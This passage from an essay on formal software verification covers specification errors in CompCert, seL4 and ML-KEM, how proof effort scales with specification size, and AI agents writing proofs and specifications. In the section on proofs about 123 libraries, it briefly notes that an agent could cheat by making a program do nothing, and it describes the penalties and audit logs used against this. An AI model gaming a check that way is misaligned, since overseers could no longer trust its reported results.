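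The 11 bugs in the connecting code arose where the verified part assumed something that the surrounding code didn't provide. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues classified such bugs separately from specification bugs, of which they counted two. But identifying assumptions about the environment is part of specification work, so that count understates how often the work went wrong.

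The study found no mistakes in how the three verified systems implemented their distributed protocols, which is the hardest part to get right. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 such mistakes. The unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

The study also tested a way to find specifications that allow too much. A tool disables parts of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If verification still succeeds, the specification probably doesn't require the disabled part. Rediscovering the IronFleet gap took an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third, and someone first had to tell the tool which functions to try. This method can reveal a missing requirement only if the code already meets it, because otherwise there is nothing to disable.

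### CompCert and the wrong processor

CompCert has had more outside testing than most verified programs. In 2011 researchers tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Fonseca and colleagues report that this exposed more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

Six of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which was unverified at the time, and produced wrong code. Two others arose because CompCert's specification of the PowerPC processor left out the size limit on numbers inside certain instructions. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected it.

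The researchers then spent about six years of processor time looking for cases where the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 generated wrong code. They found none, and CompCert was the only compiler they tested with this result. The seL4 project's page *seL4 Proofs* cites this result as evidence of how strong verification can be.

Random testing can expose a specification error only if the error affects what the compiled program does, and some of CompCert's errors did not. AbsInt's release notes *CompCert 3.5* (2019) list two mistakes in the descriptions of processors. One was in how PowerPC interprets register 0 in certain memory accesses, and the other was in a flag that x86 processors set when they compare fractional numbers. In both cases the compiler's output worked correctly on real processors but "was proved correct against the wrong specification".

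Later versions corrected similar mistakes for RISC-V, another processor family. *Release 3.10* (2021) changed the description of one register, and AbsInt's *CompCert v3.11* fixed how a conversion treats invalid numbers. Some fixes still concern other parts of the compiler. For example, AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* (February 2026) corrected minor errors in how the compiler evaluates expressions in advance.

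A specification error can also be harmless until someone improves the program. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* describes mistakes in the lists of registers that certain operations overwrite, on three kinds of processor. Some operations overwrote the register that holds a function's return address, but the lists omitted it. This caused no trouble because CompCert always saved that address elsewhere. A common optimisation skips this step in functions that call no others. If a developer had added it on one of the affected processors, every proof would still have succeeded, but the compiled program could have returned to the wrong place.

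*A more precise, more correct stack and register model for CompCert* (Barany, 2018) describes an even older mistake. CompCert contained a proved statement, essentially unchanged since 2006, that a program can write any value into any register and read the same value back. This is false on real hardware, because a 64-bit value doesn't fit into a 32-bit register. The proof succeeded because the model of registers did not include their size. Barany found the mistake while preparing CompCert for a processor on which two small registers can act as one large one. The same work exposed an error in the rules for reading stored values, which in the extreme case allowed reading a full 64-bit value from a single byte.

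The mistake had remained for about 12 years in one of the most closely studied verified programs. Repeating the old proofs would never have exposed it. Somebody found it when they needed the specification for a new purpose. Arm's users found mistakes in its processor specification the same way.

### What "confidential" leaves out in seL4

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, over more than 15 years of tests and use. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the kernel's assumptions about hardware and compilers.

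This record concerns only whether the code matches the specification, so the project also tests the verified code to check that the kernel's interface does what the developers intended.

The seL4 researchers have also explained that their confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns another's secret from how long something takes. The theorem also excludes hardware state that the model omits, such as the contents of caches, which keep recently used data where the processor can reach it quickly. One program's activity changes what is in the cache, and another program may notice the difference in speed.

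The theorem also requires all interrupts except the timer's to be disabled. An interrupt is a signal that a device needs attention, and it can reveal what the device is doing if it arrives while an unrelated program is running. With interrupts disabled, a system has to check its devices at intervals instead, which restricts how people can build on the kernel. *seL4 Proofs* adds that confidentiality holds only between the separate domains of one of the kernel's schedulers, not between every pair of programs.

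These limits were stated openly, so they are not mistakes in the proof or ordinary oversights. But a customer who wants two rival companies to share one machine probably expects "confidential" to include timing. For that customer the specification lacks a requirement, and discovering this after the system is built would be as expensive as discovering any other specification error that late.

### Two cases from 2026

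The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a test of a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in Lean. The author, a programmer, used the AI model Claude to help run the program on unusual inputs. In 105 million runs the application code had no memory errors, which supports what had been proved about it. The test still exposed two bugs. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs and that the proof relied on. The other let an attacker disrupt the program. The author attributed this bug to a missing specification, meaning the proof had left out something a user would care about.

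In the same year Symbolic Software (2026), an outside firm, reported an error in the specification itself. It had examined libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen promotes as formally verified. The error concerns ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers and later expands them again, which requires dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. With *x* as the compressed number and 3,329 as ML-KEM's fixed modulus, the correct formula and the one in the specification are

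correct: (3329*x* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

specified: (3329*x* + 1664) / 2ᵈ.

For *d* = 4 and *x* = 1, the correct result is 208, but the specification gives 312. The constant 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, so it would be right for a division by 3,329. Compression uses that division, and the constant may have been carried over from there.

A proof can expose this mistake, unlike the wrong value of *N* in the road example. Code that follows the ML-KEM standard gives 208 where the specification requires 312, so nobody can complete a proof that the code matches the specification. A mistake of this kind can remain only if nobody has finished that proof or if the code contains the same mistake.

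## How does the cost grow with the size of the specification?

The verified systems described so far are small. Even seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, while a web browser has millions. Estimating the cost of a larger specification requires knowing whether doubling its length doubles the work or more than doubles it. The best data come from three studies that the seL4 researchers published between 2013 and 2015, which relate the sizes of specifications, code and proofs to each other and to effort.

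### Specification, code and effort

Staples and colleagues found in 2013 that, function by function, the sizes of seL4's specifications correlate with the size of its code. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) gives the correlation with C code size as 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95 for the executable specification.

The 2013 study also tried COSMIC function points, a standard way to estimate a program's size from its requirements. seL4 had no requirements document, so the researchers counted function points from the user manual. The counts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the C code and 0.31 with the abstract specification, and neither result was statistically significant. The formal specification was therefore a much better guide to the size of the code than the manual, at least for this one system. The result also means that a specification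 of a program's full behaviour grows in step with the program. At seL4's ratio, a specification of 100,000 lines would describe about 180,000 lines of C.

Staples and colleagues reported in 2014 that effort grows linearly with lines of proof. Klein and colleagues give an R² for this relationship of 0.91 for whole projects and 0.93 for 24 individual contributions. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line or curve accounts for. The two analyses found different amounts of effort per line, but in both, twice as many lines of proof took about twice the effort. Someone who could predict the length of a proof could therefore predict the effort it would take.

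### 15,018 lemmas

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) looked for such a predictor. It analysed 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems used to build a large proof, from six projects in the proof assistant Isabelle, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. Four of the projects were parts of the seL4 proof. The other two, JinjaThreads and SATSolverVerification, came from a public library called the Archive of Formal Proofs. JinjaThreads is about a language similar to Java, and SATSolverVerification is about programs that look for ways to make a logical formula true.

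The researchers measured the size of a lemma's statement by counting the different definitions needed to write it, including those it uses indirectly. In an example from *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018), statement A needs 100 definitions and statement B needs 200 others. If C means "not A or not B", its size is 303, which counts the 300 definitions behind A and B plus one each for C, "not" and "or". The size of a lemma's proof similarly includes the proof of every other lemma in the same project that it relies on, each counted once.

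This measure exaggerates the size of some lemmas. The lemma "either C or not C" has a size of about 300, although it is true whatever C means. The researchers therefore also calculated an idealised size, which leaves out any definition that the proof never uses. For this lemma, the idealised size is 2.

For each project they fitted a curve of the form

proof size = *as*² + *bs* + *c*,

where *s* is the statement size. Matichuk's thesis gives these results:

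| Project | Idealised size of main theorem | Lines of proof | R², raw size | R², idealised size | *a*, idealised size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 949 | 32,214 | 0.845 | 0.937 | 0.043 |
| seL4 first refinement | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.724 | 0.799 | 0.017 |
| seL4 integrity | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.006 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.154 | 0.730 | 0.008 |
| JinjaThreads | 453 | 39,821 | 0.457 | 0.694 | 0.12 |
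| SATSolverVerification | 57 | 21,788 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 4.1 |

Within each project, proof size grew roughly with the square of idealised statement size. Straight lines and exponential curves fitted badly, and adding a cubic term barely improved the fit. Raw statement size predicted proof size worst in the confidentiality project, because many lemmas there mentioned the whole abstract specification while stating something much more general. Nobody can calculate idealised size until the proof is finished, so it can't be used to forecast new projects.

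The fit is also less impressive than its 15,018 data points suggest, because they are not independent. Each lemma's proof size includes the proofs of the lemmas beneath it. The value of *a* varies almost 700-fold between projects, so a curve fitted to one project would be useless for another. The main theorem about SAT solvers needs only 57 definitions but has a much longer proof than seL4's integrity theorem, which needs 1,083. This is partly because the integrity proof builds on earlier seL4 proofs, which its measured size does not include.

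In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on the whole archive, which then had 215 entries. R² was above 0.7 for 50 entries and between 0.5 and 0.7 for another 50. The rest had a worse fit or too few lemmas. The best fits were mostly in software verification, which supports the original result in that field, although Matichuk was an author of both studies. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that statement size alone is not enough to estimate proof size. In one entry, nearly every lemma mentioned the same large definition, so the lemmas had nearly the same statement size regardless of proof length.

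No formula relating cost to specification size can hold for every program. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but took more than 350 years to prove, and a short program's correctness could depend on it. Conversely, a program with 100,000 complicated lines that never run would be trivial to verify. Matichuk assumes that real software rarely resembles either case.

### From lemmas to whole systems

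Matichuk attributes the quadratic growth to the need to show that each of *n* properties holds across *k* lines of code, which takes on the order of *n* × *k* lines of proof. Doubling both the code and the number of properties makes the proof four times as long, while doubling the code alone only doubles it. The quadratic result therefore depends on larger systems having more properties that the whole system must preserve.

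seL4 has many such properties. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved more than 150 invariants, most of them connected to others. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it has to be sure that nothing still refers to the old contents. It checks only whether the capability for that block has any descendants in the kernel's tree of capabilities. This quick check is safe because of several facts about the whole kernel. Every object that refers to other objects has a capability somewhere, every capability to an object in the block descends from the block's own capability, and references between objects can be followed in both directions. Any operation that broke one of these facts could make the check unsafe, so the team had to prove that no operation does.

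Heiser extends the relationship from single lemmas to whole systems. He expects the length of a system's proof to grow with the square of the size of its specification, because an invariant can depend on much of the system's state and much of the code can change that state. He finds this intuitive, but notes that the 2015 study covered only proofs that people wrote interactively, so the relationship may not hold where a solver finds the proof.

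Klein and colleagues (2017) combined the three studies in a similar way, but were more cautious about the result. Nobody had shown that the number of definitions behind a lemma corresponds to lines of specification. The studies also used finished specifications, while a manager has to estimate when the specification is still changing. The Trustworthy Systems research group's page on this work, *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, still lists how large a proof a given specification and program will need as an open question. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) proposes estimates that need no data from similar projects, but tests its guidelines on only one kernel.

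If the quadratic relationship holds for whole systems, it strengthens Heiser's case against proof-to-code ratios. He had already argued that a team can lower the ratio by proving less. He also objects that comparing ratios makes sense only when proof and code grow in proportion. If proofs grow with the square of the specification, a larger system will have a higher ratio even when its team works just as efficiently. The table uses his counts for the six systems compared earlier. The last column, calculated from those counts, divides thousands of lines of proof by the square of thousands of lines of specification.

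| System | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification | Proof divided by specification squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 19 | 34 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 15 | 68 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 6.4 | 14 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| "XXX" | 10 | 8.3 | 14 |
| "YYY" | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

seL4 has the most proof per line of code, but in the last column it has the lowest figure of the three systems with hand-written proofs. That column is fair only if the quadratic relationship is right. If proofs actually grow linearly, dividing by the square flatters whichever system has the longest specification, which is seL4, the system Heiser helped create. The six systems can't settle the matter. CertiKOS has a shorter specification than SeKVM and four times as much proof, so something other than length must account for much of the difference.

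### What changes to seL4 cost

The seL4 team's record of kernel changes is more direct evidence of how much interaction matters. Klein and colleagues (2009) report that adding a system call that carries out a short, fixed sequence of existing calls took a day to design and program, and less than a person-week to re-verify. The team also found that re-verifying small optimisations with no visible effect always took little effort, roughly in proportion to their size.

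Adding reply capabilities took much more work. A program that receives a request now also receives a single-use capability to answer it, which the kernel deletes after the reply. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and some of those conditions did not hold when it did so in the middle of passing messages. The team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants, and then prove the changed invariants again for the whole kernel.

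These changes show that the number of connections can matter far more than the number of lines. They do not test the quadratic relationship, because the kernel stayed about the same size. An earlier extension, which added interrupts, address spaces and Arm page tables, is a better test. It made the Haskell prototype 37% larger and modified another 12% of the existing code. Re-verification took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the time already spent on verification.

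If proof effort grew with the square of code size, a 37% increase in code would have added about 88% to the effort (1.37² ≈ 1.88). The observed increase was 32%, which is close to linear growth. This is only one case, and the verifiers had more experience and better tools by then, which could have hidden a steeper increase. Still, the new features added many invariants that the whole kernel had to preserve, which should produce quadratic growth.

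### Dividing a system into modules

Engineers usually deal with complexity by building a system from parts that are largely independent. Heiser gives a formula for what this could save. Suppose verifying a system with a specification of size *S* costs *V*, and the cost grows with *S*². If the system divides into *k* equal modules, each has a specification of size *S*/*k* and costs *V*/*k*². All *k* modules together then cost

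*k* × *V*/*k*² = *V*/*k*.

Ten modules would together cost a tenth as much as the undivided system. Heiser calls this vastly over-simplified. Real modules differ in complexity, someone must prove that they work together, and their specifications will almost certainly be longer in total than the original, because each module needs a description of what it expects from the others. If the total length grows by 20%, the cost rises by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44, and dividing a system in two saves 28% instead of 50%. If it grows by 41%, dividing the system in two saves nothing, even before counting the work of proving that the halves fit together.

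Heiser thinks seL4 can't be divided this way. Its designers had already moved everything separable out of the kernel, and the parts that remain are almost all connected to one another. A large part of the proof therefore went into invariants about the whole kernel.

File systems are easier to divide, and Klein and colleagues (2017) tried to take advantage of this with BilbyFs, a file system they wrote in Cogent. This programming language has rules that prevent different parts of a program from changing the same data through separate references. The BilbyFs team did not have to prove, as the seL4 team did, that objects in memory never overlap. Proof took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines of Cogent, compared with 1.65 per 100 lines of C for seL4. Klein and colleagues put the real saving at a third to a half. The proof covered only two of the file system's operations. Cogent's compiler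 also generates part of the proof automatically, so modularity explains only some of the saving.

### A specification of 100,000 lines

The following calculation applies seL4's rates to a specification of 100,000 lines, about 20.4 times as long as seL4's. It is not a forecast. It starts from the 4 person-months the seL4 team spent drafting its abstract specification and the 11 person-years it spent on seL4-specific proofs, and leaves out the effort of building tools. All results are in person-years.

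| Assumption about proof effort | Drafting | Proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to the specification | 7 | 224 | 231 |
| Grows with the square of the specification | 7 | 4,581 | 4,588 |
| Grows with the square, but the system divides into 20 equal, independent parts | 7 | 229 | 236 |

The total is about 230 person-years with linear growth and about 4,600 with quadratic growth. The difference comes entirely from the assumption of quadratic growth, which has good support for lemmas within a project but little for whole systems. Matichuk made a similar extrapolation for a program with 100,000 lines of code and expected it to need tens of millions of lines of proof.

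Dividing the system into 20 parts brings the total back to nearly the linear figure because each part has 5,000 lines of specification, about as many as seL4, and takes about as much effort to prove. This requires the parts to be independent. If their specifications were 25% longer in total, the proof would take about 360 person-years, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. All the proof figures assume that people write the proofs by hand, and machine-written proofs that needed little human effort would lower them.

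The estimate of 7 person-years for drafting assumes that the hundred-thousandth line takes no longer to write than the first, although its author has far more existing definitions to keep it consistent with. None of the three studies measured whether drafting slows down as a specification grows. The estimate also leaves out corrections made during the proof, as well as the design work behind the specification. If the 2 person-years spent on seL4's prototype also grew in proportion to the specification's length, design and drafting together would take about 48 person-years. At the rate of the TCP/IP project, 100,000 lines would take about 128 person-years, which includes tools and testing but no proof of the code.

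## How far has AI reduced the cost?

The estimates for a specification of 100,000 lines were based on people writing the proofs by hand. By late 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were writing machine-checked proofs about real programs. The proof checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the agent or read its proofs. No tool can check in the same way whether a specification matches what people want, so the costs of proof and specification may fall at very different rates.

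### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published one of the largest demonstrations of formal verification by AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is about 360 times the length of the seL4 project's proof files in 2015.

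Nobody wrote a new specification for each library. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random bytes into a library to find out whether it crashes, which their developers maintain for a Google project called OSS-Fuzz. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and the test into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code it adds checks that turn memory errors and undefined behaviour into crashes.
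2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

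The full statement is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. This must hold for every reply the modelled operating system can give and every way it can arrange the program's memory. Some tests include further assertions, for example that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, and the proof then covers those too.

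Library developers had supplied the tests, Theorem supplied the two models, and all 239 theorems used one generic property, so each library must have needed almost no additional specification work. People still had to guard against cheating, since an agent could make a program crash-proof by making it do nothing. The project penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for auditing. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the tests, the theorem statements, the two models and the Rocq checker, but does not have to read the proofs.

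The work exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing is unlikely to find because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The article gives about 600,000 lines as a typical proof size for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. In earlier projects, effort grew in proportion to lines of proof, but that relationship can't be used to estimate human effort when an agent writes the lines. Computing time still costs money, and Lim and colleagues say that the cost of generating proofs, among other things, still has to come down.

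The theorems apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs with all their library code built in, and they assume that the hardware works correctly. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic presented what it believes is the first published proof about a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family that is far more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

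Anthropic and Theorem also tried more demanding specifications. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a formal definition of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. In the project's tests, the new interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements involved known edge cases. If the new interpreter provably follows the formal definition, the definition itself presumably differs from CPython in these cases, and only a comparison of the two could reveal that.

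### One read or two?

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz test makes a poor specification because it usually uses a library in only one way. They constructed an example in which a program opens a stream, reads from it and closes it. The library should limit each read to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits each read to the stream's total length. If the stream has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at byte 40. The library allows it because 40 is less than 64, and the program reads 16 bytes past the end.

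The fuzz test for this library reads only once, so it never crashes, and an agent can prove this. The proof doesn't cover a second read, though a developer who sees the label "verified" would probably expect it to.

Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 projects with public proofs to find out how much real fuzz tests leave out. On average, the fuzz tests called 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for zlib, 6.5% for the data-format library cJSON and 0.7% for the web cache Varnish. Tests for the two libraries with 100% coverage may still call the functions in only one order.

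The researchers then had agents write broader tests, which turn the input bytes into any legal sequence of calls. The agents read each library's code and documentation to work out which sequences are legal, and wrote the ordering rules in temporal logic. In the example, a program may read only from an open stream:

(¬*read* W *open*) ∧ □(*close* → X(¬*read* W *open*)).

Here X means "at the next step", and *p* W *q* means that *p* holds until *q* happens, or forever if *q* never does. Under this rule, no read comes before the first opening, or between a closing and the next opening. The agents extracted 234 such rules for the 29 libraries, and the new tests call 89.3% of the functions on average.

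Lim and colleagues checked the new tests by hand against the documentation. They report that light inspection was enough and that they did not have to rewrite any tests. But they left out two large cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a test covering all of a library's functions would be too large to review properly.

The new tests were released as challenges for others to prove. The proofs should be harder, because the agent has to find an invariant that holds after any number of calls. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never exceeds the stream's length. Finding invariants was also most of the work in the first refinement proof for seL4, so a broader specification brings back work that wasn't needed for the fuzz tests.

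### A kernel in 102 days

Xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching at MIT, is a fairer comparison with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code with help from Claude (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The work took 102 days, including building a new proof framework. If both worked full-time throughout, they spent less than seven person-months, compared with 20.5 person-years for seL4's correctness proof. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's announcement.

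The two projects proved different things. seL4's specification describes every operation a program can request, while the main xv6 theorem describes what may appear on the console when a user types certain commands. If the user types "echo hello world", for instance, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers several processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment, but it doesn't guarantee that any output will ever appear or that programs can't learn each other's secrets. A supporting theorem establishes the kernel's invariants.

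The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4 by Heiser's count. It has about 180 lines per machine instruction, more than five times as many as a typical library in the Anthropic project. Part of that gap probably comes from the more demanding theorem and the interactions between cores.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich were "heavily involved" in designing the intermediate layers and specifications, but they did not have to inspect the proofs. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal description of RISC-V, which is part of the theorem's assumptions about the environment.

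seL4's effort figures give a rough idea of how much cheap proof can save. The kernel and its correctness proof took 272 person-months. If agents had built all the proofs and tools, people would still have spent 26 person-months on the prototype and the C code and 7 on the two specifications. They would also have had to settle the 300 changes that the first proof prompted in the abstract specification, for which the earlier guesses were 2 to 15 person-months. The total would be 35 to 48 person-months, between a sixth and an eighth of the original, and nearly all of it would go into design and specification. Specification would become the bottleneck even though it took no longer than before.

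### How often are AI-written specifications right?

Agents can also write specifications, but these are harder to evaluate than proofs because a specification can pass every automatic check and still describe the wrong behavior. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing TLA+ from English descriptions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, collected results from other studies in *The proof is in the spec* (2026).

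| Task | Source | Score for form | Score for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ from an English description | Bisharat and colleagues | 87% parse | 16% satisfy the stated properties, or 26% if the model knows which names to use |
| TLA+ from the code of real systems (SysMoBench) | Tolmach and Klaus | Near 100% | About 46% agreement with the code |
| Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics | Tolmach and Klaus | 89.5% compile | 60.5% faithful |

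The first row gives the results for the model with the most correct specifications. Models may do worse in TLA+ than in other languages because they were trained on so little of it. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) notes that only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public, compared with millions of samples of C, Python and Java. The test dates from July 2026, so newer models may score higher.

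Bisharat and colleagues judged the meaning of each generated specification by using the model checker TLC to check it against a list of properties. This test can be too strict, because a specification that describes the right system fails if its name for a property differs from the one on the list. It can also be too lenient, because a specification that never leaves its starting state may get an empty pass, where nothing happens that could violate a property. The researchers removed 46 of the 146 specifications they first considered for the test because these had only one reachable state and would have passed for any model. The share of specifications counted as correct ranged from 1.7% to 18.7%, depending on how the researchers treated mismatched names and empty passes. Even a meaningful pass shows only that the generated specification satisfies the listed properties as the specification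 itself defines them.

SysMoBench compares specifications with the behaviour of real code. In one case, its developers asked Claude to specify how the database etcd implements Raft, an algorithm that keeps copies of data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check, although it had little to do with etcd. Another AI-written specification, of the coordination service ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real program overwrites.

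The gap between form and meaning implies that roughly a third or more of the Lean statements that compiled differed in meaning from the original mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus show how this can happen with an example from another study, in which researchers gave a model the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model wrote the statement in Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from a condition that can never hold, so the false step became a provable theorem.

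Most studies give a model correct programs and count a successful verification as a good result, so they don't test how it handles faulty code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, used 500 correct and 903 incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems. They gave each model the problem statement in English and a program, without telling it whether the program was correct. Verification against a faithful specification should succeed for a correct program and fail for an incorrect one.

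Some incorrect programs still passed, either because the specification was too weak or because the program's error had misled it. Suppose a sorting program drops repeated numbers, so that [1,0,1] becomes [0,1]. A weak specification might require only that the output is in order. A misled specification might require each different number to appear exactly once, which accurately describes the faulty program. To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues ran each specification on up to 40 test cases and recorded which results it accepted. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. The specifications also predicted whether a program met its requirements less accurately than an informal method in which a model reasons about the program in English.

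### Who confirms the draft?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted much of this in December 2025. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and that the difficulty would then move to defining the specification. Kleppmann still expected a large saving, because writing a specification takes far less time than writing a proof by hand. The seL4 figures support that comparison. He also thought that AI agents could help by translating between formal and natural language, and called the risk of losing subtleties "manageable". The benchmark results suggest it is manageable only if someone checks the translation.

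Researchers at Galois, which doubts that most systems can have a precise specification, have emphasised different obstacles to verification. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* describes proof as the hardest and slowest part of verification and says AI can automate it. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says the remaining problem is that proofs don't fit together, because the field has dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, memory, concurrency and compilers' intermediate languages. Agreeing on one definition per language would also reduce specification work, since every specification of a C program depends on a definition of C.

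A third article, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, describes using Claude in 2025 to formalise a research paper in Lean. The author trusted the proofs but was less sure of the definitions. These made up more than 60% of the code by the author's estimate, though they seem to be about half by the article's line counts. Occasionally Claude misunderstood a concept, recorded the misunderstanding in comments, and relied on those comments later. Finding and undoing these mistakes took so long that the author thought the project had probably been slower than working by hand. Agents have since become much better at proof, but somebody still has to audit the definitions.

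How much effort it takes to audit a specification depends on how long it is and what a reader can compare it with. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) is an extreme case. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own, but the statement it proved fits on one line and mathematicians have understood it for centuries, so a mathematician who knows Lean can confirm it quickly.

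Microsoft chose a similarly favourable case for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, agents help translate public standards into Lean specifications. The Lean text closely follows the standard's structure so that reviewers can compare the two line by line. The engineers also run the specification on official test data and prove that it has the expected mathematical properties. ML-KEM was one of the first algorithms they published. Symbolic Software had found a wrong rounding constant in another library's ML-KEM specification, a mistake that running the specification on test data would probably have exposed.

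When no written standard exists, a running program can take its place. Python, for example, has a reference manual but no precise definition. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, line by line. They tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the result. By November 2026 they had 613,318 lines of Lean and 4,071 approved functions, about 16% of CPython. The TCP/IP project had taken 11 person-years to describe existing systems in this way, so AI appears to have made this kind of specification much cheaper. But a faithful copy also reproduces the original's mistakes. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, and for each one somebody has to decide what Python should do instead.

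In both projects the reviewers had an outside source to check the draft against. A team specifying a new system can check the draft only against its own intentions. It could ask a second model to review the draft, as Andrews and Zhang did, but models also make mistakes when reviewing. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. If a third of the drafts are wrong, and a judge misses a quarter of those while approving every correct draft, one in nine approved specifications is wrong.

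Some companies therefore plan to spend more human time on the specification. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype in which a team reviews and signs off a statement of what the software should do before an agent writes the code and the proof. Its diagram shows more time going to planning and less to code review than today, but the proportions are only illustrative. The software company Succinct also found the specification demanding when it had Claude verify the mathematics of its cryptographic protocols. Its report, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, says that writing the definitions and statements that readers have to trust was harder than producing the proofs. Placing the English and Lean versions of each theorem side by side made the review significantly easier.

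A mistaken specification can still help find bugs, because a developer can confirm each bug in the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise one of the company's software kits and received 16 sets of fixes. A claim that no bugs remain needs much more checking. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) notes that readers used to assume a verified system had a meaningful specification, partly because researchers had staked their reputations on it and reviewers had examined it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those reviewers can examine, and proposes that people always state which property was proved.

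## Do these figures carry over to AI objectives?

The specifications discussed so far describe software, processors or written rules. Provable-safety proposals would let an AI system operate only with a proof or quantified guarantee of safety. They also require a specification of what the AI may do to the world around it. No general-purpose AI system operates under such a specification today, so anyone estimating the cost has to extrapolate from other work.

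### What the proposals ask people to write

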